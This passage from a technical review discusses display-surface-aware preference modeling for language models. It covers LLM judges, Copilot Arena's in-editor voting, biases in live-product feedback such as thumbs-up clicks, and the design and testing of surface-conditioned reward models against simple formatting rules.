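Some judge models ignore parts of their prompts. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, instructed models to give higher ratings to bad answers, so their choices should usually have been the opposite of people's. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with people 39% of the time, and the small Llama 3 Instruct model 70%. Newer models probably follow such instructions better. A developer can check whether a judge uses information about the display by giving it the same two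 egg answers with "rendered web page" in one prompt and "read aloud by a speaker" in another. If the verdict never changes across many such pairs, the judge isn't using that information.

A general rubric doesn't supply this information. The one in *Judging the Judges* scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. In the revised results, combining it with step-by-step reasoning and a swap of the answers' order slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.73. A rubric for a phone might instead score whether the reader can see the main point without scrolling down and compare the table's columns without scrolling sideways. Such a rubric can also be too strict. SpokenElyza's, for example, may be too strict about markdown in speech.

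A judge can also look at the rendered answer. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) does this for web applications, using one judge that reads the code and another that receives only the user's request and a screenshot. A chat developer could have one judge check the text for accuracy and another view it on a phone-sized screen. But the screenshot judge in *BoT-GRPO* scores aesthetic quality, which in chat could reward answers for looking tidy even if the layout didn't help users find information such as a cooking time.

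Some models also find text harder to read in images. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares how well models understand the same text as characters and as a picture. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 8.5 points lower with pictures. When the researchers used this model to check whether text had rendered correctly, it matched people's labels on 75% of 200 samples, and most of its mistakes came from being too strict. Supplying the text along with the screenshot should help, because the judge could then use the image only for layout. For a terminal, a developer may not need an image, since a program can wrap the raw text at 80 characters and pass that to the judge.

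### Copilot Arena

All these methods still rely on someone predicting what users would prefer. Asking people while they use the answer avoids that, as SpeechPref did with listeners. The best-documented example on a screen is *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It suggests two pieces of code, one above the other, where the programmer is typing. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and each insertion counts as a vote. The programmer can also ignore both and keep typing.

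In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, or about 390 per vote. Users received free access to the models instead of pay. Most votes took several seconds, which suggests that people were reading the code before accepting it.

The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard and 0.48 with its general leaderboard, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are imprecise because they cover ten models at most. The rough 95% range for the coding correlation is about 0 to 0.9, so the editor ranking could be nearly the same as the coding leaderboard or almost unrelated to it.

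People did different work in Chatbot Arena and Copilot Arena, so the difference between the rankings can't simply be explained by the surface either. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts included code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in the middle of code, the most common task in Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks and data.

Their analysis of votes within the editor supports their claim. When the task changed from algorithm problems to work on websites and servers, the win rate shifted by more than 16.6 points for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. It shifted that much for only three pairs when the language changed from Python to another. The kind of task can therefore change a ranking considerably while the surface stays the same.

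The surface did cause one clear problem, which the researchers fixed before collecting the votes. Chat models often repeated code that was already in the file or got the spacing wrong, even when their logic was sound. The researchers let each model repeat some of the surrounding code and had a program cut the overlap. On a standard test, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate from 7% to 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56% to 73%. Without the fix, the votes would have shown a larger difference between chat and editor, much of it due to how well the models fit text into place.

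Voting in an editor has biases of its own. In Copilot Arena, users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The order of the models was random, so this shouldn't favor any of them, but the bias makes each vote only about half as informative as one between evenly placed answers. Slow suggestions also got fewer votes.

To isolate the effect of the display surface, researchers would have to show the same coding questions and answers on a chat page and in an editor, and randomly assign people to one or the other. Copilot Arena shows that collecting votes during real work is practical. Because its suggestions are code to insert, it provides no evidence about headings, bullets or bold.

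### Feedback from live products

Thumbs-up clicks, follow-up questions and abandoned conversations already give developers of popular products feedback from the surfaces people use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on a heart emoji that users can add to an answer. The researchers chose it because its meaning is clear, it is common enough in a large product, and it correlates with whether users come back. These reactions cost far less than paid labels and come from people with real questions.

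The main problem with thumbs-up clicks is who gives them and when. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in production, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but clicked after the final answer, so a model trained on the clicks favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. Models that predict clicks gave similar results to the team's ordinary reward model, but the team decided not to train on them directly and uses their predictions only as an extra score when selecting among candidate answers.

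The share of positive feedback also varied with what people were doing, such as romantic role-play or making images, so a reward model could score well by detecting the activity. Differences between display surfaces could cause the same error. Suppose 10% of answers on a web page get a heart but only 2% in a terminal, because giving one there takes a typed command. Suppose also that formatting doesn't affect whether users give hearts, but 80% of answers on the page have it, compared with 20% in the terminal. If each surface supplies half the answers, formatted ones get hearts 8.4% of the time and plain ones 3.6%. A reward model trained on the combined data would wrongly learn that users prefer formatting.

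Recording the surface and comparing only answers shown on the same one would remove this error. It wouldn't help with people who left without responding, or with a company's text-message customers, who have no feedback button and whose reactions never reach the model's developer. A product team could learn more by randomly showing some users a formatted version of an answer and others a plain version, then checking whether they ask for the information again. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend the same kind of randomized test for arenas.

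### A reward that depends on the surface

A surface-conditioned reward, r(x, y, s), would let training favor a table on a web page and a sentence in a voice assistant. The reward model takes the display surface s as an extra input, and the training loss is otherwise the usual one.

The developer first has to record the surface s with every label. A short description, such as "terminal, 80 characters wide, no markdown", is better than a code number, because the model can understand a description of a new surface but would have to learn what a new number means.

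Next, different raters should judge the same pair of answers on different surfaces. If the formatted egg answer wins 65% of the time on a page and 23% in a terminal, the score differences are +0.6 and −1.2. The 1.8 gap between them would not show up in labels from the page alone. Using the same pairs also keeps the task fixed, unlike the comparison between Copilot Arena and Chatbot Arena.

A budget then has to cover both new prompts and repeated judgments. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how to divide it when users' tastes differ. Repeating a comparison in one setting shows how strongly people there prefer an answer, while adding settings shows how widely the result applies. On display surfaces, judging a few pairs many times could establish that tables fail in a terminal, but not which kinds of table fail there.

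Finally, the developer should leave one surface, such as text messages, out of training and test the reward model on it. The test should focus on pairs where the preference reverses between surfaces. Most pairs probably won't reverse, because one answer is better on any surface, and a reward model that ignored the surface could score well on those.

Pitis and colleagues come closest to this design. They used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples in which two contexts led to opposite preferences for the same pair of answers, so a model that doesn't use the context can do no better than chance. In one example, the user requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better answer depends on whether the user cares about nutrition or the food industry.

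They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these examples and some ordinary preference data. Accuracy on new prompts rose from 86.7% to 98.5% when the context was a short criterion, and from 74.9% to 96.2% when it described the user's situation, which is more like describing a display. On a dataset from other researchers, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 78.7%, so the skill carried over partly. On Preference Bench, where context seldom changes which answer is better, the trained model scored 91.3% without context and 91.9% with it. A test of r(x, y, s) therefore needs cases where the context does change which answer is better.

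These contexts concerned content and users' aims, and a language model wrote nearly all the data. No published work seems to train a reward on human choices about the same answers across several display surfaces. However, *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) already provides the mathematics for this. It models a reward by multiplying features of the context by features of the answer, and the term v(s)·f(y) in the invented example is a simple case of that.

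A reward model that conditions on the display surface also needs the correct surface as input. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in a predicted preference is at most the error with the true context plus the change in the prediction caused by using the wrong context. Suppose the true preference for formatting in a terminal is −1.2 and the reward model estimates −0.9, an error of 0.3. If the app mistakenly reports a web page, where the estimate is +0.5, the error rises to 1.7, and better labels would reduce only the original 0.3.

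### When a rule is cheaper

A product team may not need to buy thousands of labels to learn that terminals don't render markdown. It could forbid markdown in the prompt or convert it before display. In the invented example, a perfect rule of this kind gets the full 0.36. If conversion is imperfect and leaves terminal answers at −0.3 instead of 0, the average is 0.24, so a perfect surface-conditioned reward could add only 0.12.

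Copilot Arena's fix for inserted code shows that a simple program can achieve a lot. Human labels are expensive, and each new surface needs some of its own unless the reward generalizes well, so a rule is the sensible place to start for terminals and plain text. The reward should still include a check that the model followed the rule, so that training on page labels doesn't override it. That check is already a crude surface-conditioned reward, and it needs no human labels.

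The case for labels is stronger where a rule can't make the choice. A phone can render a table, but whether a table is suitable depends on the number of columns and what the reader wants from them. A voice assistant has to decide how many of eight suggestions to mention, and removing the bullets still leaves all eight. A converter also works on an answer the model has already written, so it can't supply the better explanation the model might have given if it had planned for speech.

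A small trial could show whether the extra labels are worth buying. If raters judged 400 pairs of answers, each once on a desktop page and once on a phone, the margin of error for the formatted version's win rate would be about 5 percentage points on each surface. If the two rates were close and raters' preference reversed between surfaces for few kinds of question, the developer could keep one reward for both. If raters preferred answers with tables on the desktop and answers without them on the phone, the 800 judgments would show which tables to collect more labels on.
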